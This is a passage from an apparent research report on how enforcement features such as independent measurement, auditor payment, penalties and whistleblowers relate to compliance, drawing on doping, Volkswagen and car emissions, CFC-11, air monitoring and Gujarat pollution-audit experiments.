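WADA still listed RUSADA as non-compliant on 6 November 2026, when Russian skiers were already returning to international events (Teige, 2026, *Who Checks Russia's Skiers?*). In August, Russia's sports minister had said that changes to the law had removed the grounds for the legal dispute with WADA, and that reinstatement could follow an audit in the autumn (Balakirev, 2026, *Дегтярев заявил, что ожидает восстановления РУСАДА в правах осенью*, on the state news site Vesti). In September, RUSADA's director said that WADA's experts would not yet visit Russia because they feared for their safety (Lenta.ru, 2026, *WADA побоялось проводить очный аудит РУСАДА в России*). WADA's director general has promised to be vigilant about Russian athletes before the next Olympics (ta3, 2026, *Rusi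 sa môžu vrátiť na olympiádu, WADA však zostáva v strehu*).

### The Chinese swimmers

Unlike the Russian case, which involved proven fraud by an enforcer, the Chinese case is a dispute over whether WADA was right to believe a national agency. Twenty-three Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug, at a domestic competition in January 2021. China's anti-doping agency, CHINADA, decided that they had eaten contaminated food at their hotel, where public security ministry investigators reported finding traces of the drug in the kitchen. CHINADA did not suspend the swimmers or publish the cases. WADA reviewed the file and chose not to appeal. Thirteen of the swimmers were on China's team at the Tokyo Olympics that summer, and some won medals. Their rivals learned of the positive tests only in April 2024, from the New York Times and ARD.

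WADA says the evidence fitted contamination. The amounts were tiny, the swimmers came from different regions but had stayed at the same hotel, and some tested both positive and negative within a few days. Its scientists could not disprove the explanation, outside lawyers advised against an appeal, and the pandemic made it impossible to investigate in China. Eric Cottier, a former Swiss prosecutor whom WADA asked to review its conduct, found that it had not favoured China and that its decision not to appeal was reasonable.

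Critics, led by USADA's chief executive, Travis Tygart, reply that nobody has explained how a prescription heart drug got into a hotel kitchen. They say the rules required CHINADA to suspend the swimmers provisionally and disclose the outcome. They also object that WADA chose its own reviewer.

The test results make contamination plausible, but the key evidence from the kitchen came from the government whose athletes stood to benefit. WADA had reasonable grounds to doubt that it would win an appeal, but the secrecy is harder to defend. Testing keeps honest athletes honest partly by assuring them that their rivals are clean, and they lose that assurance when they learn from a newspaper that rivals were cleared three years earlier.

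### Who controls the checkers

Sports federations sell events and need stars, so they can lose money when they expose a famous cheat. In *Cycling Independent Reform Commission* (Haas, Marty and Nicholson, 2015), a commission set up by the UCI, cycling's governing body, examined whether the UCI had failed to enforce its own rules. According to DW's *New doping report damns cycling chiefs* (2015), the commission found that the UCI had exempted Lance Armstrong, then the sport's biggest name, from some of those rules, but it rejected the allegation that he had paid bribes to hide positive tests. Canadian Cyclist reported that the commission also concluded the UCI had cared more about looking tough on doping than about fighting it well. Cycling later moved testing to a more independent foundation.

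In 2020, a French court convicted Lamine Diack, the former president of the world athletics federation, of corruption over payments to protect Russian athletes who had doped. The federation had some control over when the 2011 survey was published. According to Petróczi and colleagues, the results were under embargo until 2016, and the paper appeared in 2017 after the federation had approved its submission. By then, newspapers and a British parliamentary committee had published some of the figures.

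In 2017 the federation, now called World Athletics, handed its doping cases to the Athletics Integrity Unit. The unit has its own board and decides whom to investigate and charge, so federation officials with a commercial interest in an event cannot quietly drop a case. It still depends on World Athletics for funding. In October 2025 the unit announced a three-year ban for Ruth Chepngetich of Kenya, who held the women's marathon world record. The ban suggests that fame does not protect athletes from the unit, but one case is not enough to estimate what share of dopers it catches.

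WADA has started to apply a similar principle to national agencies. From January 2027, the host country's agency may not plan the tests or choose which athletes to test at the Olympics and Paralympics (Xinhua, *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition*, 2026). WADA's president, Witold Bańka, said that visiting athletes had not always received the same treatment as host-country athletes (Xinhua, *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events*, 2026). USADA opposed the idea (Frodyma, *WADA Discusses Need for Independent Testing at Major Events*, 2026).

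The first Summer Games under the new rule will be in Los Angeles in 2028, so the rule restricts WADA's most prominent critic. The reform is still sensible, because no agency should choose which of its own country's medal contenders to test. But the worst of the Russian fraud took place in a laboratory, and rules about who selects athletes for testing would not have stopped it.

WADA also depends on funding from governments whose agencies it polices. *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* (Carveth, 2026) reports that the United States has withheld its dues since the dispute over the swimmers, and that the unpaid total has reached $11.4 million. That is a fifth of WADA's $56.3 million budget for 2027, and the agency's risk committee now ranks its finances as its greatest risk. Russia has not paid either, and the missing money is putting pressure on research, according to *WADA's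 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (Mile A Minute, 2026).

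## What did independent measurement reveal about car emissions and banned gases?

Until 2017, European carmakers knew in advance every second of the laboratory test that decided whether they met their carbon dioxide (CO2) limits. In this test, the New European Driving Cycle, a technician ran a car on rollers for about 20 minutes through a fixed sequence of gentle accelerations and steady speeds. But a car's CO2 emissions are almost exactly proportional to the fuel it burns, so anyone who recorded their fuel purchases and mileage could check the official figure without help from the manufacturer.

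### Designing for the test

The European Union set binding CO2 limits in 2009, with fines for manufacturers whose new cars exceeded them on average. A manufacturer could respond by building more efficient cars or by improving only the laboratory result. To improve the laboratory result, it could fit the test car with low-friction tyres, charge the battery beforehand so that the engine had less work to do, and declare a figure up to 4% below the one it had measured. The rules allowed or did not forbid much of this, so it was mostly avoidance rather than evasion.

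In *From Laboratory to Road*, Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019) compared official emissions with fuel records for about 1.3 million cars. They worked mainly for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, and took the records from 15 sources, including drivers' websites, company fleets and car magazines. Cars built in 2001 emitted about 8% more on the road than in the laboratory, and cars built in 2017 emitted 39% more. Over the same period the official average fell from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre, but the average on the road must have fallen only from about 184 to 165, so nearly two thirds of the official reduction did not occur on the road.

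Drivers who log their fuel are not typical, so the size of the gap is less certain than its growth. Tietge and colleagues report from earlier work in the series that the gap jumped when manufacturers redesigned a model. Faster driving or heavier traffic would have affected old and new designs alike, so neither explains these jumps. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2015) attributed more than half of the gap to flexibility in how manufacturers could run the laboratory test, and another tenth to technologies such as stop-start systems, which affect fuel use differently in the test and on the road.

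In *Abatement strategies and the cost of environmental regulation*, the economist Mathias Reynaert (2021) used sales data from 1998 to 2011 to examine how carmakers responded to the EU's emissions limits. The EU wanted an 18% cut in emissions, and official ratings fell by 14%. Reynaert found that carmakers lowered the ratings by adopting new technology and gaming the tests, not by making cars smaller or selling more of their cleaner models. He concluded that the standard missed its target.

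On paper, the industry met its 2015 target two years early. Better tests and stricter enforcement would have raised car prices and reduced profits, but Reynaert calculated that the environmental benefits would have outweighed those losses. The weak test therefore gave buyers cheaper cars, but Tietge and colleagues estimated that they also paid about €400 a year more for fuel than the official figures implied.

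### How road tests caught Volkswagen

Volkswagen's case involved a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and it was plain evasion. Software in its diesel cars detected laboratory tests from signs such as a steering wheel that never turned. It ran the exhaust-cleaning system properly during tests and cut the cleaning back on the road.

In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars on public roads with a portable gas analyser. The ICCT had commissioned the work for less than $100,000, expecting to show that diesels built for strict American limits were clean. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount and a Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW stayed within the limit on most routes, so it was possible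 to meet the limit in ordinary driving.

The road test revealed excess pollution but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after American regulators threatened to withhold approval for the next year's diesels. It had installed the deceptive software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

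By 2020 the scandal had cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion in fines, buybacks, repairs and legal claims, or about €2,700 for each affected car. If cheating saved €300 a car (a figure invented for illustration), Becker's formula implies that cheating would lose money on average once the chance of punishment passed 11%. Whoever approved the software must have expected a smaller chance or a milder penalty. It was reasonable to expect a milder penalty for most of the cars, since the United States had only about 5% of them but accounted for most of the cost. US courts also sent two Volkswagen employees to prison.

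Diesels from manufacturers other than Volkswagen were also dirty. *Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars* (Franco et al., 2014) measured 15 recent diesels on the road and found that they emitted about seven times the European limit on average. High emissions alone do not prove that a manufacturer used illegal software, because a car could lawfully pass the laboratory test with a design that cleaned the exhaust poorly outside the test.

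From September 2017, the EU required new models to pass a road test with portable equipment as well as the laboratory test, and by 2019 the requirement covered all new cars. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and later about 1.4 times. Diesels approved under these rules emitted far less nitrogen oxide in ordinary driving than earlier ones, and many stayed below the laboratory limit. Traffic, weather and hills vary too much between road tests for an engineer to design a car around one drive.

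Carmakers still choose and pay the firms that run their approval tests, which creates a conflict of interest like the one an experiment in Gujarat, India, tried to remove for pollution auditors. Since 2020, however, national authorities and the European Commission have also been able to test cars already on the market, and the Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

### What the fuel meters show

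The EU's road test sets no limit on CO2. For CO2, the EU introduced a longer and faster laboratory test from 2017. This about halved the gap between official and on-road emissions, according to the European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024). But the new test also gives a figure about 21% higher for the same car. If a car emits 140 grams per kilometre on the road and its old official figure was 100, its new figure is 121. The gap shrinks from 40% to 16%, although the car emits as much as before.

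Carmakers could also game the new test. In 2018, Commission officials found that some carmakers were declaring higher emissions than they had measured. The EU planned to set later targets as percentage cuts from the declared figures, so declaring higher emissions would make those targets easier to meet.

Since 2021, new cars have had to carry meters that record fuel use and distance. The European Commission used the first readings, from 617,194 cars, to calculate that petrol cars emitted 23.7% more CO2 than their official figures and diesels 18.1% more. A few manufacturers supplied most of these readings, and their cars were heavier than average. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) used readings from about 7.8 million cars, weighted to match actual sales. It found a gap of 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023, excluding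 plug-in hybrids.

Carmakers collect most of the readings, so they have some control over the evidence. National authorities have also gathered readings since 2023, and 22 countries contributed to the latest dataset, according to the European Environment Agency. There is little sign so far that carmakers have altered the data in their favour. The gap is smaller in drivers' own fuel logs, at 11% to 12%, than in the meter readings. If carmakers had doctored the readings, the meters would probably show the smaller gap.

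Plug-in hybrids, which have both a rechargeable battery and an engine, do much worse. Their official figure depends on a "utility factor", the share of the distance that regulators expect drivers to cover on electricity. For example, a hypothetical car might emit 170 grams per kilometre on its engine and nothing on its battery. With a utility factor of 85%, its official figure would be about 26 grams. If the owner drove only 25% of the distance on electricity, it would emit about 128 grams, about five times as much. The gap would come from the official assumption, and no one would have broken a rule.

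Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 also emitted about five times their official figure on the road, up from 3.7 times for those registered in 2021. For 2024 the ratio reached six, with 145 grams on the road against 24 in the laboratory, according to *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* by Transport & Environment (T&E). T&E campaigns for faster electrification, but it took these numbers from official EU data. By these numbers, plug-in hybrids emitted only 14% less than ordinary cars with engines. *Towards zero CO2 emissions* (2025), a study of cars registered between 2021 and 2023, found a larger difference, with 131 grams for petrol plug-in hybrids and 166 for ordinary petrol cars.

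The table compares official CO2 reductions with those on the road. It uses Tietge and colleagues' averages for 2001–2017, ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2024) for 2009–2022, and Díaz and colleagues for 2018–2023.

| New cars | Official reduction | Reduction on the road |
|---|---|---|
| All cars, 2001–2017 | 30% | About 10% |
| Petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid cars, 2009–2022 | 19.5% | 5.8% |
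| All cars, 2018–2023 | 28% | 15% |
| All cars except zero-emission ones, 2018–2023 | 16% | 1% |

Almost all of the recent reduction in on-road emissions has come from battery-electric cars. Among cars with an engine, the gap between laboratory and on-road emissions kept growing while meters in the cars were recording it. The most likely reason is that regulators still use laboratory results, not the meter readings, to decide whether a manufacturer has met its target.

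The EU had planned to correct the utility factor using real driving data. On 28 November 2026, the Commission said it would postpone the next correction until 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026). Member states or the European Parliament can still object. The Commission argues that the delay gives manufacturers time to invest and rewards longer electric ranges, though a bigger battery saves fuel only if the owner charges it. Volkswagen and other European carmakers had asked for more flexible targets because Chinese rivals were taking their customers, so competition led to a weaker rule rather than a violation.

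### Tracing a banned gas

The Montreal Protocol banned CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer and that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. Developing countries, including China, had to stop producing it by 2010. Governments report their own production under the treaty, and their reports suggested that production had almost ended.

Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used air samples from remote stations to show that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell only about half as fast after 2012 as before. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. Old foam and refrigerators leak CFC-11 for decades, but there was no reason for them to start leaking so much faster, so the most likely explanation was new production.

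To find the source, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used data from two stations much closer to it, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Both recorded a spike in CFC-11 whenever a plume of polluted air passed over. After 2012 the spikes grew, while stations in Europe, North America and Australia recorded nothing similar. The researchers then used computer models and weather data to work out where the plumes had come from, as they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

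Researchers traced an extra 7,000 tonnes a year of the banned gas to eastern China, mainly in or around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That was 40% to 60% of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. Nobody has located the rest. Rigby told Eos that the signal becomes more diffuse further from the source, and that large parts of the world have no station near enough to detect a regional rise.

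The measurements could show the region and quantity of emissions but not which factories produced them. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found some of the companies using CFC-11 in 2018, when 18 Chinese foam companies in ten provinces admitted to them that they used it. CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternative, so companies that obeyed the ban had higher costs than competitors that didn't.

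China had already closed some illegal plants, according to The Conversation (2019), but too few to stop the rise in CFC-11 emissions. After the 2018 findings, the government inspected foam makers across the country, closed more illegal plants and promised better monitoring. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province sentenced the head of a foam company to ten months in prison. Inspectors reported finding far less CFC-11 than the air measurements implied, perhaps because producers had hidden or shut their plants before the inspectors arrived.

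Montzka and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018–2019*, found that emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, in one year, returning to roughly their 2008–2012 average. Measurements at the stations in South Korea and Japan showed a large fall in emissions from eastern China over the same period.

The timing suggests that exposure and the crackdown worked, but they may not explain the whole decline. Eastern China's emissions of two related chemicals had started to fall a year or two before its CFC-11 emissions did, so some producers may have stopped before scientists published anything. The Chinese government also had little reason to protect the offenders, which were foam companies breaking Chinese law as well as the treaty to save money on a chemical. A government that had ordered a violation would have much more reason to resist, as Russia did over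 its banned missile.

Wind carried this evidence to other countries, so researchers could collect it without the permission that treaty inspectors need to enter a state. But emissions had already been rising for about five years when the first paper appeared, and much of the illegal gas is now in the walls of buildings, where it will leak out for decades.

### Cleaner air on measured days

American air monitoring provides a direct test of what happens when the people being checked know the date. The Clean Air Act limits the concentration of fine particles, and areas that exceed the limit face costly restrictions. Many official monitoring stations sample the air only once every six days, on dates that the federal Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance.

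Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements to study the air around monitoring stations that sampled every sixth day. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on sampling days than on the days between. Differences between workdays and weekends cannot explain this gap, because a six-day cycle falls equally often on every day of the week. Zou found no such pattern around stations that sampled every day, and the gap disappeared where a six-day station closed.

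The gap was widest in periods of high pollution, when an area was most at risk of breaking the limit. Cities were also about 10% more likely to issue air-quality warnings on sampling days. These warnings ask residents to drive less and firms to cut their emissions, so local governments seem to have helped make those days cleaner. Concern for people's health would not explain why they issued warnings more often when the filter was running, though it may have motivated some of them.

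The average difference of 1.6% between monitored and unmonitored days is small compared with the gap for cars. Volkswagen's software could change a car's behaviour within seconds and at no cost, whereas a city has to persuade thousands of drivers and businesses to change theirs. But a 1.6% difference can still affect whether an area meets the legal limit. From 2012 to 2024 the yearly limit for fine particles was 12 micrograms per cubic metre. An area whose air averaged 12.15 on unmonitored days would record about 11.96 on monitored ones and appear to comply.

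Sampling every day, or on secret dates, would remove this advantage, and automatic monitors already make daily readings practical. But state and local agencies propose the sites for most stations, subject to federal approval, so they could still influence the results by proposing cleaner streets.

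## Which features of enforcement went with compliance?

The table compares the regimes described so far. A question mark in brackets marks a cell that depends on a disputed estimate or on judgement.

| Regime | Estimated violation | Who detects it | Chance of detection | Penalty against gain | Who pays the checker | Parties to watch | Benefit of staying inside the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
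| AI chip controls | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by end of 2025 (?) | Prosecutors, reporters | About 25% (?) | Fine of up to twice the sale, and prison, against up to double the money | Seller or government | One main chip designer, many resellers | Nvidia's supply and repairs |
| CoCom | Unknown | Spies, insiders | Unknown | Over $100 million in lost sales against $28 million gained (Toshiba Machine) | Governments, which trusted applicants | Exporters in every member state | Western markets |
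| Controls on Russia | About half of lost trade replaced, some of it lawfully (?) | Researchers with customs data | Unknown | Bank sanctions can exceed the gain, but seldom threaten China (?) | Governments | Thousands of traders (?) | Western banking |
| Biological weapons treaty | At least one vast programme | Defectors | Low for many years (?) | Very little (?) | No checker | Nearly every state | Little (?) |
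| Chemical weapons treaty | Syria hid part of its programme | Inspectors, intelligence | High for declared stocks, low for hidden ones (?) | Brief air strikes, lost votes | Member states | Nearly every state | Others' restraint |
| Nuclear treaty | At least 6 of about 185 states | Inspectors, spies, exiles | Unknown | Sanctions or attack against a bomb (?) | Member states | About 185 states | Help with nuclear energy |
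| INF Treaty | One Russian missile type | American intelligence | High (?) | End of the treaty | The rival state | Two | The rival's restraint |
| Data protection (cookies) | 72% of websites | Anyone with a browser | High, but 1.3% of cases end in a fine | Up to 4% of revenue, mostly uncollected | Governments | Millions of organisations (?) | Little, and lost advertising income |
| Anti-doping | A fifth to under half of athletes at one championship (?) | Laboratories, insiders | 1 in 40 or less at that event (?) | A ban of some years against medals and money | Governments and sport | Thousands of athletes (?) | The right to compete |
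| Car CO2 limits | Road emissions 39% above official figures in 2017, mostly by lawful means | Drivers' fuel records | Near certain | None for lawful gaming | Carmakers | A few dozen companies (?) | The right to sell cars |
| Diesel software | 11 million Volkswagens | University engineers | Low before 2014 (?) | About €2,700 a car against a much smaller saving (?) | Carmakers | A few dozen companies (?) | The right to sell cars |
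| CFC-11 ban | About 13,000 tonnes a year | Air monitoring stations | High for a region, low for one factory (?) | Closure or prison against a cheaper chemical | Governments | Many small factories | Aid for poorer states |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be ranked. But high maximum penalties did not guarantee compliance. European data protection law allows some of the largest fines in the table, and most websites that researchers checked still appeared to break it. The table has the fewest firm numbers on detection, although Becker's formula depends on it.

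Testing whether a feature of enforcement causes compliance requires changing it for some parties and not others. Four economists did this in a study of factory pollution in Gujarat, India.

### Changing who hires the auditor

Gujarat requires factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures the pollution in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. No firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the board can strike off auditors who file false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while proper sampling at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably inventing some of their readings.

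Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system over two years. They took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
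- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the study, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories still under the old rules. The table shows the share of readings within the legal limit, calculated from the study's regression results.

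| | According to auditors | According to repeat readings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New rules | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old rules, auditors often reported pollution just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining the scheme.

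In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at comparison factories. A few extremely dirty comparison factories account for part of this difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance, so the compliance rate alone does not reflect most of the reform's effect on pollution.

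The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the factory's power over 70% of the time. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. An honest report therefore exposed mainly the worst polluters to these penalties, and those were the factories that reduced their pollution.

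The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Two comparisons offer clues, though neither was randomized. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors who had recently had a reading repeated became more accurate even at factories under the old rules. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would have worked without the checks, since auditors could have kept the money and continued as before.

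About 30% of factories filed no audit under either set of rules, although the board could close them for not filing. Two years was too short to show whether the colleges would eventually collude with the auditors. The extra monitoring and clean-up cost about $1,300 per factory, and the researchers tentatively value the benefits at $7,300.

### Twice the inspections

The same economists ran a second experiment in Gujarat, on the government's own inspections. It covered 960 factories, of which 481 received extra visits, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments. The extra visits, which the researchers assigned at random, more than doubled the inspection rate. The paper of the same title (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly.

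Inspectors found fewer extreme violators on the random visits than on the visits the board chose. When the board made its own choices, it inspected half of the factories less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten visits. The researchers estimate, using a model fitted to the experiment, that the board's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also found the board knew little about how much each factory polluted, so better measurement would help it choose which ones to inspect.

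The result is stronger evidence against spreading inspections evenly than against inspections in general. Most of the extra visits probably went to factories whose breaches were too small to bring a serious penalty. Random checks still give the best estimate of how many parties are cheating. An enforcer that chooses its own targets can catch worse offenders, but it can also spare its favourites, as cycling's governing body did when it exempted Lance Armstrong from some of its rules.

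### What the reviews of many studies found

Research on American factories gives a more favourable view of ordinary enforcement. *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) reviewed studies that linked regulators' actions to later pollution. Inspections and penalties reduced later violations at the factory concerned and at other factories, and also reduced emissions. Fines often deterred other factories nearby, according to a summary in The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012). Even factories that already obeyed the law cut their pollution further, perhaps to leave a safety margin.

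Corporate crime in general is harder to deter. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies. Neither new laws nor punitive sanctions had a significant effect on their own. Regulatory policies, such as regular inspections, deterred companies in some kinds of study but not others. Only combinations of measures consistently deterred both companies and individuals.

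*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier and larger review by some of the same researchers, covered 106 studies. It also found that combinations worked consistently, though the effect was small, and that laws had a small effect. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which rates research reviews, has high confidence in this review and low confidence in the one by Schell-Busey and colleagues. But Simpson and colleagues warn that most of the underlying studies were poor and that their findings were sometimes contradictory. Older studies were more likely to find that enforcement worked, possibly because their designs were weaker.

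These findings conflict less with the American pollution research than they seem to. A pollution regulator that inspects a factory, fines it and orders it to install equipment is already using a combination of measures. Pollution is also easier to measure than fraud or bribery. In *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, Alm and Shimshack (2014), who also drew on research into taxes and workplace safety, concluded that deterrence is real but has limits, and that it cannot explain all the compliance researchers observe.

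For treaties, the broadest evidence is a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and others, which covered 224 studies. Poirier and Hoffman summarise it for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Only trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended effects. The other treaties covered the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. Among these, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design choice that seemed able to improve results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not linked to better results.

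The review is a poor test of the record of weapons inspections, which its finding about oversight seems to contradict. It left out treaties between only two countries, so it could not include the inspected destruction of Soviet and American missiles. It also measured effectiveness rather than compliance.

A treaty's subject may also explain both its design and its results. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that trade agreements exchange benefits, so a member that loses from a breach has a reason to bring a case. When a government mistreats its own citizens, other members lose nothing comparable, and human rights treaties rely on reports and complaints instead. Weak enforcement may therefore be common in the treaties that would be hardest to enforce anyway.

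Poirier and Hoffman report that studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its later entry into force. They suggest that negotiation itself changes how governments behave. But the same pattern would appear if governments signed once they were ready to comply, as von Stein argued about IMF members.

The grades in this section describe how well the evidence supports a link between each feature and compliance. Strong evidence comes from an experiment, or from several independent comparisons that agree. Moderate evidence comes from at least one careful comparison with supporting cases. Weak evidence comes from separate cases, or from comparisons that conflict.

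### Likelihood and severity of punishment

Moderate evidence suggests that compliance improves when punishment becomes more likely. The strongest is the American finding that a fine on one factory deters its neighbours. The legal maximum for the neighbours has not changed, so they probably now think the regulator is more likely to act against them. In Gujarat, however, doubling the number of inspections achieved little. The chance of a punishment that hurts seems to matter more than the chance of an inspection, which may lead only to a warning letter.

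The evidence that severe penalties alone improve compliance is weak. The huge cost of Volkswagen's scandal could not deter managers who didn't expect it. However, websites that risked large fines but had little to gain from Europe cut tracking more than sites with mostly European visitors.

Fines are also a poor measure of how severe enforcement is, because many companies spent more on complying after they were caught than on the fine itself. According to The Regulatory Review, the US Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement in the 2011 financial year required companies to invest about $19 billion in pollution control, while they paid $168 million in fines.

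### Independent measurement

There is strong evidence that independent measurement exposes violations and moderate evidence that it reduces them. The best example is CFC-11, whose emissions fell soon after air measurements exposed the illegal production.

Monitoring alone did not always bring compliance. The gap between cars' official and real emissions kept growing even with fuel meters, probably because the readings carried no penalty. Detection alone also failed to bring Russia back into compliance with the treaty that banned its missile.

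### A checker that the checked party does not pay

The Gujarat audit experiment is strong evidence that auditors report more honestly when the company they check doesn't choose or pay them and someone else repeats their work. That evidence is for all these changes combined, in one Indian state over two years. The evidence that companies then behave better is moderate, because pollution fell mainly at factories that the state pollution board was likely to punish.

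Stopping athletes or companies from paying their own checkers achieves little if the checker's employer also gains from the violation. Russian athletes did not hire the Moscow anti-doping laboratory, but the state that controlled it wanted them to win. The Gujarat reform guarded against this problem by having outside colleges repeat the auditors' readings.

### Few parties or a supply bottleneck

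Two governments or one manufacturer should be easier to watch than thousands of traders. The 1987 missile treaty fits this idea, since only two states had to destroy missiles and each could concentrate its inspectors on the other. Poirier and Hoffman also found signs that treaties negotiated by fewer countries had larger effects, though they call this relationship only suggestive.

The evidence that a bottleneck helps compliance is weak. AI chips are a counter-example. Nvidia designs most of the restricted chips that smugglers want, but it has less control once the first buyer resells them. A bottleneck helps only if the company that controls it knows who the final user is and is willing to lose the sale. European carmakers were also few and easy to find, but the gap between their official CO2 figures and their cars' actual emissions still grew large.

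### Whistleblowers

Insiders exposed several of the largest violations in the table, including the Soviet germ weapons programme and Russian doping. This is moderate evidence that insiders help detect violations where inspectors have no access or have joined the fraud. The evidence that fear of whistleblowers prevents cheating is weak. The Soviet programme ran for many years even though tens of thousands of people could have informed on it.

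Disclosure to an official may not be enough either. In the Russian doping case, little happened until the insiders went to a broadcaster. An experiment in China, reported in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2022), suggests why publicity made a difference. Whenever a firm broke pollution limits, the researchers randomly assigned it to a public or a private complaint. Public complaints to the regulator on Weibo, a social network, reduced violations by more than 60%. Private complaints had a more modest effect, according to a later draft of the paper. The complaints came from citizens, not company insiders, so the experiment is better evidence for the effect of publicity than for that of whistleblowing.

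### Loss of market access

Moderate evidence links compliance to threats that put far more business at risk than the forbidden sales were worth. The best cases are Volkswagen, which confessed after a threat to keep its next diesels off the American market, and India, whose electronics sales to Russia fell after the US reportedly warned Indian banks.

The Montreal Protocol combines such a threat with a reward. It restricts members' trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty. It also has penalties for members that break the rules and money to help poorer ones comply (Chemnick, 2022, *How the Montreal Protocol helped save the climate*). Within about twenty years, every UN member had joined and the world had phased out more than 99% of its production and consumption of ozone-depleting substances, according to Eos. Some production, such as illegal CFC-11, escaped the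 official count, but the overall decline is far too large for hidden factories to reverse. Cheaper substitutes may also have contributed to the decline.

Threatening to exclude a large economy is less believable than threatening a small trader, because carrying out the threat would hurt both sides instead of barely hurting the enforcer. European governments, for example, hesitate to punish China for supplying Russia.

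### Clear rules

A clear rule removes honest mistakes and makes a breach easier to prove. The best supporting case is again from Gujarat. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, by Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, reports an experiment in the city of Surat that randomly placed some factories in a market for permits to emit particles. Factories in the market complied by holding enough permits to cover their emissions, and they did so 99% of the time. According to ThePrint, an Indian news site, only 66% of factories under the ordinary rules complied.

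The two percentages measure compliance with different duties, since a dirty factory in the market could comply by buying permits from a cleaner one. The 20% to 30% fall in emissions that ThePrint reports is better evidence that the market worked. But the market also made compliance cheaper, so clarity may have contributed little.

When limits are precise, companies also know exactly what to design around. Nvidia designed its A800 and H800 chips this way, and carmakers designed cars around the laboratory test. In those cases, companies complied well with the wording of a clear rule but often avoided its intended effect. The evidence that clear rules alone change the outcome is weak.

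### Why strong enforcement can look useless

Enforcers tend to concentrate on the worst offenders, which can make effective enforcement look harmful. Suppose that dirty factories break a rule 80% of the time without inspections and clean ones 20%, and that inspections halve the rate at any factory. If a regulator inspects only the dirty factories, their violation rate falls to 40%, which is still twice the rate at the clean ones. A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that inspections double the violation rate.

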